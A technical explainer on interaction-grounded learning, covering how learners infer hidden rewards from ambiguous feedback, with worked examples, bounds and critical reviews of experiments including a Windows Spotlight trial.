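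The proof uses that value of ρ(1 − ρ) for every action, but it is too high for actions that earn a reward less than one time in K. With four actions, the proof sets ρ(1 − ρ) to 0.19. For the lamp, which the patient almost never wants, the true value is about 0.05, so the error could be four times as large as the formula gives. A bound with 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)) in place of one factor of K would cover this case.

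The table also shows that better information about the blanket would help. The blanket limits η because the patient welcomes 40% of random blanket offers, which is close to one half. If someone knows that she hardly ever wants a blanket on hot afternoons, the device can use offers made then as the baseline. The blanket's margin rises to 0.4, the smallest margin becomes the 0.2 for water, and the device needs only a quarter as many rounds to determine the signs.

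The guarantee applies to a stored batch of rounds, and Xie and colleagues don't give a regret bound. But since the error shrinks like 1/√n, a learner that explores first and then exploits could divide its time as described for E2G, and its regret would again grow like T^(2/3).

### Tests on classification data

Xie and colleagues tested AI-IGL on 271 public classification datasets. In each round, the learner saw an example and guessed its label. It then received two numbers as feedback: its own guess, and a 1 or 0 for whether the guess was right. The learner wasn't told what either number meant. Every dataset had at least three labels, and no label applied to more than half of the examples, so random guessing was a suitable baseline for every action. Each method used a linear model, and the results are averages over 20 trials.

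| Datasets | Always the most common label | 2021 method | AI-IGL | Reward shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 271 | 25.3% | 15.7% | 35.7% | 58.0% |
| The 83 with at least 70,000 examples | 22.6% | 11.9% | 50.1% | 58.4% |

The 2021 method did worse than always naming the most common label. We would expect this from the arithmetic example, where the method's objective favors a constant answer regardless of how common that answer is.

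AI-IGL did much better, but on small datasets it often learned very little. On one with 150 examples and three labels, it was right 37.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while a learner that saw the rewards was right 89.0% of the time. On a larger dataset, with 70,000 examples and ten labels, AI-IGL reached 84.2% and the learner with rewards reached 89.9%. Of the 15 dataset properties the researchers compared, the number of examples per label best predicted whether AI-IGL would come close to the learner with rewards. This fits the theorem, in which the error depends on the amount of data relative to the number of actions.

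AI-IGL's accuracy also dropped more than that of the learner with rewards when the labels were hard to predict. On an extreme case, a dataset with a million examples and five labels, even the learner with rewards scored 29.9%, no better than always naming the most common label, and AI-IGL scored 12.0%, worse than random guessing. The covariance formula suggests a reason. If a linear model can hardly predict from the context whether an answer is right, f₁ − f₀ is close to 0 for every action, so the choice of decoder is close to arbitrary.

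Xie and colleagues left open whether this sensitivity is unavoidable when the reward is hidden. It was avoidable in these experiments, because the shortcut that would have solved the 2021 digit task also works here. After any guess, the feedback could take only two values, and the rarer one had to mean "right", no matter how unpredictable the labels were. The results are therefore better evidence of how much data AI-IGL needs than of its ability to interpret difficult feedback.

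Another test used pictures of handwritten digits as feedback. After a right answer the learner saw a digit three higher than its answer, and after a wrong one a digit three lower, wrapping around between 9 and 0. An 8 therefore meant "right" after the answer 5 and "wrong" after the answer 1. AI-IGL reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 9.2% for the 2021 method and 87.6% for a learner that was given the rewards.

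When the feedback instead showed a 1 for right or a 0 for wrong, regardless of which answer was given, AI-IGL and the 2021 method both reached 86.1%. So on this task, allowing for feedback that depends on the action did not reduce accuracy when the feedback didn't depend on it. But this task had plenty of data, with about 60,000 pictures and only ten possible answers. The results on the small datasets show what can happen with less data.

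### The simulated brain signal

Xie and colleagues also simulated the number-guessing task, in which a person imagines a 7, an 8 or a 9. For each of 666 trials, a program based on real fMRI data generated three patterns of activity in the parietal cortex, one for imagining the number, one for seeing the guess, and one for judging it. The learner received the first pattern as context and a weighted average of the other two as feedback, so it had to separate the judgement from the sight of the guess.

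| Noise in the feedback | 2021 method | AI-IGL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32.6% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 33.8% | 76.6% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 64.3% |

With three numbers, random guessing is right 33.3% of the time, so the 2021 method learned nothing. AI-IGL learned the task at all three noise levels, but its accuracy dropped by 25 percentage points between 1% and 10% noise. This kind of noise makes the feedback harder to decode. The theorem requires perfect decodability, so it can't be used to predict the method's accuracy under such noise.

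The simulation satisfies context conditional independence by design, because the feedback does not include the pattern for the imagined number. In a real brain, this condition may not hold. Someone who imagines a 9 and sees a 7 probably still has the 9 in mind while judging the guess. Xie and colleagues cite the slowness of fMRI as one reason why the recording mixes perception with judgement, and the same slowness could mix in some of the imagination too.

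Such a leak could lead the learner to conclude that showing a 7 is right whenever the person is thinking of a 9. Suppose that in the rounds where the screen showed a 7, the feedback reveals whether the person had imagined a 9. The predictor "the person imagined a 9" and the decoder "the recording shows a 9" then agree in every round, and their covariance is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22. The correct pair, which detects whether the person imagined a 7, has the same covariance. The learner can't use the baseline to tell the pairs apart either, because each number comes up a third of the time.

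An experiment with real people would show how serious this is. Xie and colleagues think one is feasible with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a portable method that also measures blood oxygen but doesn't need a scanner. Their results all come from simulated signals.

### What followed

Few later papers have studied action-dependent feedback. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 review lists the 2022 paper as the one that allowed feedback to depend on the action, and cites no later theorem that improves on its result or removes its need for perfect decodability.

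Hu and colleagues returned to assuming full conditional independence in 2024. Their method enforces this assumption, so it does not allow for feedback that legitimately contains the action. They acknowledge that noise related to the action or the context can break the assumption.

In the same year, Zhang and colleagues instead assumed action conditional independence, which suits recommender systems but rules out the brain signal that motivated the 2022 work.

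## Feedback that differs from person to person

People who feel the same way about something may show it differently. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* cites research in which older users of a recommender system clicked more than three times as often as younger ones. Counting every click as one unit of satisfaction would make the older users appear more than three times as satisfied.

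In that paper, Maghakian and colleagues introduced *action conditional independence*, y ⊥ a | (x, r), which lets each user express approval in their own way, as long as they do it the same way for every option. In AIhub's example, Lassie the dog wags her tail because she is excited about dinner, while Garfield the cat wags his because he is angry at being served kibble. A learner can handle both, provided that Lassie's wagging means the same thing at dinner as it does on a walk.

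The assumption is only roughly true of recommender systems. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that people's reactions can depend on the content as well as on the person.

### A sign for every context

Suppose the bedside device also serves a second patient, who wants the same things as the first but has the opposite habits. He raises his hand to wave away 90% of unwelcome offers, but also raises it after 20% of welcome ones.

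| Item, hot afternoon | Welcome to both | First patient raises hand | Second patient raises hand | Both patients together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 80% | 76% | 34% | 55% |
| Music | 30% | 41% | 69% | 55% |
| Blanket | 10% | 27% | 83% | 55% |
| Lamp | 0% | 20% | 90% | 55% |

If the device pools the films of the two patients, every item gets the same score, and the raised hands reveal nothing about what either of them wants. It has to look at each patient separately. For a given context, the average decoded reward is again a straight-line function of the true one:

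E[ψ(x, y) | x, a] = ψ₀(x) + Δ(x) · R(x, a).

Here each context has its own line, so the learner can compare actions within a context but can't compare contexts. This is better than the previous section's case, where each action had its own line and the learner could compare only contexts, because a policy never has to choose between contexts. If the second patient's gestures were much vaguer than the first's, his line would be flatter, but the learner would still rank his four items either correctly or in exactly reverse order.

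The sign can be reversed separately in each context, so knowing what a raised hand means for one patient doesn't help with the next. A ward with 100 patients has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs, even if the patient's identity is the only context that affects the gestures.

The 2022 method doesn't work here either. It learned a separate decoder for each action, which is possible because there are only K actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, the conference version of the 2024 paper, that the equivalent here would be a separate decoder for each context, and there could be infinitely many contexts. A learner may never see the same context twice.

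### Guessing the action from the reaction

Even if the device makes its offers at random, someone who knows the patient well could guess what was offered from only the film of her reaction. If she looks pleased, it was probably something she likes.

Maghakian and colleagues turned this idea into a method they call *inverse kinematics*. The term comes from robotics, where it means working out a robot's movement from its result, such as the position of its hand. In IGL, it means using the context and the feedback to predict which action the learner took. The formula follows from Bayes' rule in five steps.

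1. By Bayes' rule, P(a | x, y) = P(a | x) · P(y | x, a) / P(y | x). If the learner chooses uniformly at random, P(a | x) = 1/K.
2. Under action conditional independence, the probabilities of the feedback after a reward of 1 and of 0 don't depend on the action. Call them p₁(y | x) and p₀(y | x). Then P(y | x, a) = R(x, a) · p₁(y | x) + (1 − R(x, a)) · p₀(y | x).
3. Let S be the sum of the expected rewards of all K actions in context x. A random action earns a reward with probability S/K, so another use of Bayes' rule gives P(r = 1 | x, y) = (S/K) · p₁(y | x) / P(y | x). The same holds for r = 0, with 1 − S/K and p₀.
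4. Substituting these into the first step gives

P(a | x, y) = P(r = 1 | x, y) · R(x, a)/S + P(r = 0 | x, y) · (1 − R(x, a))/(K − S).

5. If the feedback reveals the reward without error, one of the two probabilities on the right is 1 and the other is 0. The chance that the action was a is therefore R(x, a)/S after a success and (1 − R(x, a))/(K − S) after a failure.

Swapping the two rewards in any one context swaps the two terms in the fourth step, which leaves their sum unchanged. The sign symmetry therefore still holds, separately in each context.

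Suppose a third patient always blinks twice after a welcome offer and once after an unwelcome one. The device offers him five things, with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Out of 1,000 random offers, we would expect these counts.

| Item | Expected reward | Times offered | Two blinks | One blink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Juice | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Toast | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
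| Music | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Lamp | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All five | | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

Of the 200 rounds with two blinks, 80% were offers of tea, 10% juice and 10% toast. These percentages match the expected rewards because the expected rewards happen to add up to 1. Of the 800 rounds with one blink, 5% were offers of tea, 22.5% juice, 22.5% toast, 25% music and 25% the lamp.

So anyone who sees two blinks can be fairly sure that the device offered tea, while one blink could have followed almost anything. When few actions are welcome, a success narrows down which action was taken much more than a failure does, and the device can use this difference to work out which reaction means success.

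### A threshold that never overestimates

The device can now estimate the reward in each round. It computes how likely the action it took was, given the patient's reaction, and records a reward of 1 if that probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

In this example, any threshold between 0.25 and 0.8 works. After one blink, no item has a chance above 0.25, so the device always correctly records 0. When it offers tea and detects two blinks, the chance of tea is 0.8, so it correctly records 1. When it offers juice and detects two blinks, the chance of juice is 0.1, so it records 0 although the patient wanted the juice.

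| Item | Chance after two blinks | Chance after one blink | True expected reward | Estimated expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Juice | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Toast | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Music | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is correct for the best item and never too high for the others. This is enough to find the best policy, because that policy's estimated value is correct and no other policy's estimated value can exceed its own true value, which is at most the best policy's value.

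A signal counts in this method only if it depends on the action, so AIhub's description of the method as learning which signals are rare for each user is a little misleading. If the patient coughs once a day for no reason, the cough is rare, but each of the five items has the same 0.2 chance of having preceded it, so the device records 0. Maghakian and colleagues also note that rarity alone does not lead the learner to treat a feedback signal as a reward.

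Their threshold is twice the probability with which the learner chose the action, or 2/K for random choices. If random actions fail more than half the time, feedback from a failure can at most double the probability that a given action was taken, so any case above the threshold is a success. The rule also identifies every success if each action is either always welcome or never welcome in a given context, since after a success each welcome action has probability 1/S, which is more than 2/K.

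When rewards vary by chance, the rule can miss all of them. Suppose the five expected rewards are 0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 and 0, which add up to 2.4. After a success, the probability that the best item was the one chosen is 0.95/2.4 = 0.396, just below the threshold of 0.4, so the rule would never record a reward. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to such cases in 2024 and worked out what else the learner has to know.

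### The sparsity conditions

Zhang and colleagues require two numbers, α and θ, that satisfy the following conditions in every context.

- The expected rewards of the K actions add up to at most α, and α is less than K/2.
- The best action has an expected reward of at least θ, and θ is greater than α/(K − α).

They set the threshold at θ/α, and the proof that it works is short.

1. After a failure, the chance of any action is (1 − R(x, a))/(K − S), which is at most 1/(K − α).
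2. After a success, the chance of the best action is its expected reward divided by S, which is at least θ/α.
3. The second condition, divided by α, reads θ/α > 1/(K − α). No failure can therefore reach the threshold, and every success of the best action does.

For the patient who blinks, α = 1 and θ = 0.8 satisfy both conditions, because 0.8 is greater than 1/4. In the example where the older rule failed, α = 2.4 and θ = 0.95 satisfy them only narrowly. The best item's chance after a success is 0.396, and the highest possible chance after a failure is 1/2.6 = 0.385.

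The first condition settles the sign because it excludes the mirror world, where the expected rewards add up to K − S, which is more than K/2. Under perfect decodability, the mirror image is the only other reward function that fits the data for a given context, unless all the actions in that context are equally good. The first condition would therefore be enough for a learner that could work out both lists of chances exactly. The second condition lets the learner use a single threshold in every context.

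To see what can go wrong without the second condition, suppose a patient welcomes each of four items 30% of the time and never welcomes the lamp. These probabilities sum to 1.2, well below 2.5. After a success, each of the four items has a 0.25 chance of being the one offered. After a failure, the lamp has a chance of 1/3.8 = 0.263. A failure therefore points to the lamp more strongly than a success points to any item, so any threshold low enough to catch the successes would also count every offer of the lamp as a success. The second condition excludes this patient because 0.3 is less than 1.2/3.8 = 0.316.

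Both conditions must hold for each person, not just for the ward on average. Consider a patient who always welcomes four of the five items and never the lamp. His expected rewards add up to 4. His displeasure identifies the lamp with certainty, while his pleasure leaves four equally likely items. The device would therefore mistake his displeasure for approval and offer him only the lamp, even if it served everyone else well.

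With two actions, the conditions again exclude the most natural problem, in which exactly one of two answers is right. A success shows that the answer was the right one and a failure shows that it was the wrong one, so both reactions identify the answer equally well. Other problems with two actions can meet the conditions. If tea is welcome 80% of the time and the lamp never is, the sum is 0.8, and tea's 0.8 is greater than 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. The margin is small, since the chance that the action was the lamp after a failure is 0.83, while the chance that it was tea after a success is 1.

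The proof also needs perfect decodability. The original patient's expected rewards satisfy both sparsity conditions, with α = 1.2 and θ = 0.7, but her gestures are unreliable. When she raises her hand on a hot afternoon, the chance that the device had offered water is 0.76/1.64 = 0.46. The threshold is 0.7/1.2 = 0.58, so the device would never record a reward. Her gestures contain enough information to rank the four items correctly, as the straight line shows, but the fixed threshold doesn't use that information.

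### Replacing the step with a ramp

So far we have assumed that the device has the exact probability of each action. In practice it has to estimate these probabilities, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem. It trains a model on N random rounds to predict the action from the context and the reaction. The device records which action it offered, so every round has a correct label. Because one model serves all contexts, what it learns from one patient can apply to similar patients, and what it learns from one conversation can apply to others.

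Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But a tiny error in the chances can cause a large error in the reward. With α = 1 and θ = 0.8, the threshold for the patient who blinks and the true chance of tea after two blinks are both exactly 0.8. If the model estimates the chance as 0.79, the device records 0 for every welcome cup of tea, and the estimated value of offering tea drops from 0.8 to 0.

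They replace the step with a ramp, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. For an estimated chance v, the recorded reward is

- 0 if v is below θ/α − σ,
- (v − θ/α + σ)/σ if v is between θ/α − σ and θ/α,
- 1 if v is θ/α or more.

The width of the ramp is σ = ½ · (θ/α − 1/(K − α)), so the ramp begins halfway between the highest possible chance after a failure and the lowest possible chance of the best action after a success. In the example, these chances are 0.25 and 0.8, so the ramp begins at 0.525 and σ is 0.275. An estimate of 0.79 now gives a recorded reward of 0.96 instead of 0.

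Such a function is *Lipschitz*, meaning its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, here 1/σ, or about 3.6. With exact chances, the ramp keeps the two useful properties of the step. It gives the correct reward for the best action and never overestimates the reward for any other.

Moving the step to the halfway point would be simpler than using a ramp and might work nearly as well. The step is fragile mainly because it sits at θ/α, the edge of the safe range. At the halfway point, it would record a wrong reward for tea only if the estimate were off by more than σ, which rarely happens when the average error is small. It could still miss successes of the other items, but that would only lower their estimates. The same reasoning gives the same rate for a learner that first explores and then commits to a policy. The ramp has a clearer advantage when the learner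 must also predict the recorded reward of every action, as in the second algorithm below, because a step can make those targets jump.

### Two algorithms with the same bound

The first algorithm of Zhang and colleagues explores for 2N rounds by acting at random. It uses the first N to train the model that predicts actions, and the other N to find the policy with the highest average recorded reward, which it then follows for good. The loss per round of that policy is at most about K/(σ√N), ignoring constants and logarithms. The regret over T rounds is therefore at most about

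2N + T · K/(σ√N).

The two terms balance when N is about (KT/σ)^(2/3), and the total then grows at the same rate as N, which is T^(2/3) for a fixed problem.

The factor σ measures how clearly successes stand out. When one of ten answers is right, σ = ½ · (1 − 1/9) = 0.44. When four of ten are right, σ = ½ · (1/4 − 1/6) = 0.042, and the bound is about five times as large.

The second algorithm explores at random for only the first N rounds, to train the same model. It then keeps a running estimate of each action's recorded reward and uses *inverse-gap weighting*, choosing an action less often the further its estimate falls below the best one. Each such action is chosen with probability 1/(K + γ · gap), and the action with the highest estimate gets the remaining probability. With five actions and γ = 100, an action whose estimate is 0.5 below the best is chosen 1.8% of the time, and one that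 is 0.05 below is chosen 10% of the time. The algorithm therefore spends few rounds on clearly bad actions, but its bound is still T^(2/3) because it also needs the initial random rounds.

Choosing actions at random hurts a service with real customers, so Maghakian and colleagues trained their model on rounds where the learned policy chose the actions. A good policy earns rewards often, so successes no longer stand out as rare in these data. To correct for this, they gave more weight to rounds with actions the policy rarely chose, which made the weighted data resemble data from random choices.

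### Users with opposite conventions

In 2022, Maghakian and colleagues tested whether inverse kinematics works when users mean opposite things by the same word, though they had no regret bound. They used Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data. The learner saw an example and one of 100 user names, guessed the type, and received one of 100 words in reply.

The researchers had divided the words into 50 good and 50 bad ones and the users into two equal groups. Users in one group replied with a good word to a right guess and a bad word to a wrong one. The other group did the reverse. The way words change meaning over time inspired this design. "Terrific", for example, once meant "inspiring terror". The learner's data did not include the groupings of users or words.

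Averaged over all users, a good word is as likely after a right guess as after a wrong one, so a decoder that ignored the user would have been useless here. The learner represented each user and each word as a point on a plane. After training, the users formed two clearly separate clusters, and so did the words. The paper shows this in a plot but gives no error rate. Each user had a consistent convention and there were no accidental replies, so the test shows that the method can recover the sign for each user when its assumptions hold exactly.

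Their other public test used news posts on Facebook. Facebook once ranked posts by a formula that counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like", and later gave more weight to comments. The researchers collected the posts that ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and The New York Times published on their pages between May and November 2016, along with each post's number of comments, shares and reactions. They treated the readers of each outlet as one context. In each round, a learner chose a post for one outlet's readers and received a simulated reaction.

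They compared their learner with two contextual bandits, one rewarded for emoji reactions and one for comments.

| Learner | Readers it served badly |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for emoji reactions | CBS News and CNN |
| Rewarded for comments | ABC News, Fox News and The New York Times |
| Inverse kinematics | None of the five |

Readers of CBS News and CNN often used emojis to express displeasure, so the first bandit learned to annoy them. The second did well with CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among three of the five groups. A fixed interpretation of a signal was right for some readers and backwards for others, which is the sign problem in a realistic setting.

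The success of the third learner is weaker evidence. It distinguished three levels of reward and had been told that the "angry" reaction is always negative, which neither bandit knew. The posts and counts were real, but the researchers had to decide for themselves which posts had pleased which readers, using the same counts. They then drew each simulated reaction from a distribution that depended only on the kind of reader and the reward, so action conditional independence held by construction. Whether real readers react to an election story and a recipe in the same way is a separate question. (The researchers also ran a trial on a real image recommendation service, where two levels of reward turned out to be too few.)

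### Digits whose meaning depends on the question

Zhang and colleagues adapted the handwritten digit task to feedback that depends on the context. The learner saw a picture of a digit and guessed the digit. It then received a picture of the next digit up if the guess was right, or the next digit down if the guess was wrong, wrapping around between 9 and 0. A 4 therefore meant "right" when the original picture showed a 3, and "wrong" when it showed a 5.

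The learner had 60,000 rounds. It used 5,000 random guesses to train its model for predicting actions. Only about 500 of those guesses would have been right, or about 50 for each digit. The table gives averages over four runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Algorithm | Recorded reward | Average true reward over all rounds | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, then commit | Step | 0.614 (0.012) | 72.6% (1.5) |
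| Explore, then commit | Ramp | 0.638 (0.042) | 75.9% (4.9) |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Step | 0.718 (0.006) | 89.4% (4.0) |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Ramp | 0.740 (0.022) | 90.3% (3.7) |

The choice of algorithm made a large difference. With the ramp, the algorithm that kept learning reached 90.3% and the one that stopped reached 75.9%, although their regret bounds grow at the same rate. The algorithm that kept learning gathered new examples for its policy throughout the 60,000 rounds, while the other had only 5,000 rounds to do so.

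The advantage of the ramp is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues call it a clear margin, but it is 3.3 percentage points for one algorithm and 0.9 for the other, and the runs with the ramp varied by 4.9 and 3.7 points. Four runs are too few to establish so small a difference. The test was also fair to the step. The theoretical threshold θ/α in this task is 1, at the edge of the safe range from 0.11 to 1, but the researchers tried thresholds between about 0.33 and 0.65. A step near the middle of the range is less fragile than one at the edge.

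They don't explain how they chose among these settings. If they chose by accuracy, the true labels had some influence on the results, and a deployed learner couldn't choose the same way because it would have no accuracy figures.

### Chatbot answers and simulated replies

The last experiment is closer to practical use. Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations with chatbots. For each question, a language model with 32 billion parameters wrote one good answer, and a much weaker model with half a billion wrote four bad ones. The larger model also played the user. Given the question, an answer, and an instruction on whether the user was satisfied, it wrote the user's next message.

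The learner chose one of the five answers and saw only the reply. For the first 10,000 questions, it chose at random and used the replies to train a language model to estimate which answer a reply belonged to. It then used the ramp to learn a policy on the other 10,000.

The researchers set α to 2.5 and θ to 1, with a ramp from 0.3 to 0.4. This α is exactly K/2, a boundary value that the first condition excludes. It caused no problem because exactly one answer was good. The chance of the chosen answer was then at most 0.25 after a complaint and 1 after praise, with the ramp between them. A designer can therefore be cautious about α without knowing exactly how many answers are good.

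The average true reward rose as the learner practised, and the recorded reward stayed below it, as the theory predicts. The paper shows both only as curves. But the learner started from a language model that had already learned from human writing what a complaint looks like, so it did not have to learn what the replies meant from scratch.

The replies may also have violated action conditional independence, because the simulated user read the answer before replying. Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia and a bad answer says Sydney. A user who replies "No, it isn't Sydney" is dissatisfied, but the reply identifies the answer almost perfectly. The answer's estimated probability given the reply would be close to 1, so the learner would record a success. Specific complaints are therefore more likely to mislead this method than vague ones. In the experiment, such errors must have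 been less common than successes the learner missed, because the recorded reward stayed below the true one.

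## More than two reward levels, and rewards that come after several steps

So far every reward has been 0 or 1, and every reaction has followed a single action. In the easiest of those problems, the learner needed only one yes-or-no fact to find the best policy. It needs more information if the reward has a third level or if a reaction comes only after several actions.

### Six orders and an unknown distance

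Suppose an offer can leave the patient pleased, indifferent or distressed, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. She responds by raising her hand, lying still or turning her head away, and each reaction always corresponds to the same reward. Even if the device sorts its films into these three groups without error, it can assign the three rewards to the groups in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

Suppose she raises her hand after 50% of offers of lively music, lies still after 20%, and turns away after 30%. For soft music, the figures are 25%, 75%, and 0%. For the lamp, they are 0%, 40%, and 60%.

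| Raised hand | Lying still | Turning away | Lively music | Soft music | Lamp | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.60 | Soft music |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.40 | Lively music |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.20 | Soft music |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.75 | 0.20 | Lamp |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Soft music |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.60 | Lamp |

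All six rows fit the films equally well, and each of the three offers is best in at least one row. If reactions differ between people, the device starts with the same six possibilities for every patient.

Knowing the order of the rewards is still not enough to choose the best action. Suppose the device knows that a raised hand is good, lying still is neutral and turning away is bad, but not how bad. If turning away counts as −1, soft music is the better choice, with an expected reward of 0.25 against 0.20 for lively music. If turning away counts as −0.5, lively music rises to 0.35 and becomes the better choice. The switch happens at about −0.83. The device can't learn the right value from the films, because they show how often she turns away but not how much she minds.

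This problem doesn't arise with two levels, because any two values rank the policies in the same way as long as the good level has the higher value. Each further level adds one unknown distance, so four levels have two unknown distances, along with 24 possible orders.

### Why two levels were too few

Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues added a third reward level in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* because they saw in production data that their two-level learner sometimes maximised obviously negative reactions.

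That learner used inverse kinematics, counting a reaction as a success if the action is much more likely given that reaction. This works when successes are the only rare outcome. But people ignore most of what a recommender system shows them, so strong dislike is rare too.

Suppose a service shows a user one of ten pictures at random. He likes the beach, dislikes the spider and ignores the other eight. A "like" therefore means the picture was certainly the beach, and a "dislike" means it was certainly the spider. After no reaction, each of the other eight has a chance of 0.125. The threshold is 0.2, twice the prior chance of 0.1, so only the like and the dislike pass it, and a two-level learner scores the spider as highly as the beach. In AIhub's example, a dog called Lassie shakes with fear when she hears the neighbour's lawnmower. She rarely shakes, so the learner would treat the shaking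 as approval and try to make her shake more often.

A two-level reward, with 1 for approval and 0 for everything else, violates action conditional independence. Among the pictures with a reward of 0, only the spider produces dislikes, so the reaction still depends on the picture after we fix the reward. The assumption holds again if dislike has its own reward level.

Maghakian and colleagues showed this failure in a simulation with five signals: like, dislike, click, skip and no reaction. The two-level learner improved steadily when users had two levels of satisfaction, but when they had three, it swung back and forth between pleasing and annoying them.

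### The "definitely negative" signal

The three-level method narrows the six orders down to one in two steps.

1. It assumes that a person shown random items is indifferent more than half the time. As with failures in the two-level method, a reaction that more than doubles the chance of an action can't then be indifferent, so it must be extreme, meaning approval or dislike. This fixes which group gets the value 0 and leaves two orders.
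2. The designer supplies a *definitely negative* signal, which never follows approval and follows dislike at least some of the time. A dislike button is an example. It decides between the two remaining orders.

In the simulation, annoyed users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time and skipped the item otherwise. The three-level learner still learned what users liked, and never went through a phase of maximising dislike. When Maghakian and colleagues made dislikes even rarer, the learner took longer but eventually performed about as well.

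To use the signal, the learner has to turn it into a score. Let α be the probability that a disliked item draws the definitely negative signal. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, the score is

- 0 if the chance of the action, given the reaction, is at most twice its prior,
- −1/α if the chance is higher and the signal is present,
- 1 if the chance is higher and the signal is absent.

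The large negative score is meant to offset the dislikes that come without the signal, which the learner scores as approval, but it offsets them only partly. With α = 0.2, 100 dislikes include 20 with the signal, which score −5 each, and 80 without it, which score 1 each. The total is −100 + 80 = −20, so the average score for a dislike is −0.2 instead of −1. In general, the average is −α.

The three levels are in the right order, but their spacing is wrong, which can change the learner's choice. A picture that a user likes 30% of the time and dislikes 50% of the time has a true value of −0.2. If the learner detects every extreme reaction, it scores the picture at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and prefers it to one that the user ignores. A score of 1 − 2/α, here −9, would correct the average, since −180 + 80 = −100.

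### When people use the dislike button differently

The idea of a partial signal comes from *positive and unlabeled learning*, in which only some examples of one class are labelled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the field. For instance, a medical record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but the patient may also have undiagnosed ones. In the recommender system, dislikes with the signal are the labelled examples, and the remaining extreme reactions are a mixture of dislikes and approvals.

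Most methods in this field assume that the labelled examples are *selected completely at random*, meaning every example of the class has the same chance of getting a label. The three-level method also assumes this, and α is that chance. The designer has to choose α, because the data don't determine it without further assumptions. For example, if 10% of extreme reactions carry the signal, half of all extreme reactions could be dislikes with α = 0.2, or a fifth could be dislikes with α = 0.5.

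Bekker and Davis point out that labels are often not random. For example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their symptoms' severity and their socioeconomic status. Use of a dislike button also seems unlikely to be random. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* itself cites research that men leave more dislikes on YouTube than women do, as evidence that people communicate differently. Using a single α for everyone ignores this difference.

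Suppose the designer sets α to 0.2, but one user presses the button for only one in ten pictures he dislikes. Ten dislikes then score −5 + 9 = 4, or 0.4 each. The learner would therefore choose a picture he always dislikes over one he ignores, so it has the wrong sign for his dislike. Replacing the −5 with the repaired score of −9 would only bring the average for his dislikes down to 0.

Missed dislikes are a separate problem because they raise an action's estimate. In the two-level method, missing a success only lowered the estimate for an inferior action, which did no harm. Suppose a user likes picture A 50% of the time and dislikes it 30% of the time, likes picture B 25% of the time and never dislikes it, dislikes two other pictures 90% of the time, and ignores the remaining six. After a dislike, the chance that the picture was A is 0.3/2.1 = 0.14. That is below the threshold of 0.2, so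 the learner records 0. It therefore values A at 0.5 instead of its true value of 0.2, and chooses it over B, which is worth 0.25. This would happen even if the user pressed the button every time.

This mistake cannot occur if each person always reacts to a given item with the same level. In that case, fewer than half the items are extreme, so a dislike more than doubles the probability of each disliked item from its prior. Zhang and colleagues' extension to rewards that vary by chance covers only two levels.

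### The production trial

Maghakian and colleagues also tested the method on millions of interactions, spanning several days, from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies the service as Windows Spotlight. Each interaction produced only one of four outcomes: a click, a like, a dislike or no action.

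The benchmark was the policy in use, a contextual bandit with a reward function that engineers had tuned by hand. According to AIhub, the tuning took years of trial and error. Maghakian and colleagues say it used about ten times as much historical data as their learners had. Nobody knew how satisfied the users were, so the researchers compared the number of clicks, likes and dislikes. In the table, 1 means the same as the policy in use, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

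| Period | Learner | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two levels | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
| A | Three levels | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
| B | Three levels | 1.010 (1.000–1.020) | 1.026 (1.006–1.049) | 0.918 (0.890–0.955) |
| B | Bandit rewarded for clicks | 0.979 (0.968–0.990) | 0.959 (0.935–0.977) | 1.311 (1.234–1.348) |

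(The paper's caption describes the figures for period B as relative to the bandit rewarded for clicks, but that bandit's own row would then have to be 1 throughout. The poster for *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* gives the same three-level figures as relative to the production policy, which makes sense of the table.)

The evidence against using only two reward levels is strong. The two-level learner drew about a third more dislikes and 5% fewer likes than the policy in use, and the interval for each ratio excludes 1.

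The three-level learner's performance varied by period. In period A, all three of its intervals include 1, so it was about as good as the hand-tuned policy, though the interval for dislikes is too wide to support much of a conclusion. In period B, it drew 8% fewer dislikes and slightly more likes. Microsoft Research says it outperforms the hand-tuned reward, but that is true only of period B. Matching years of engineering with a learned reward is still a considerable result.

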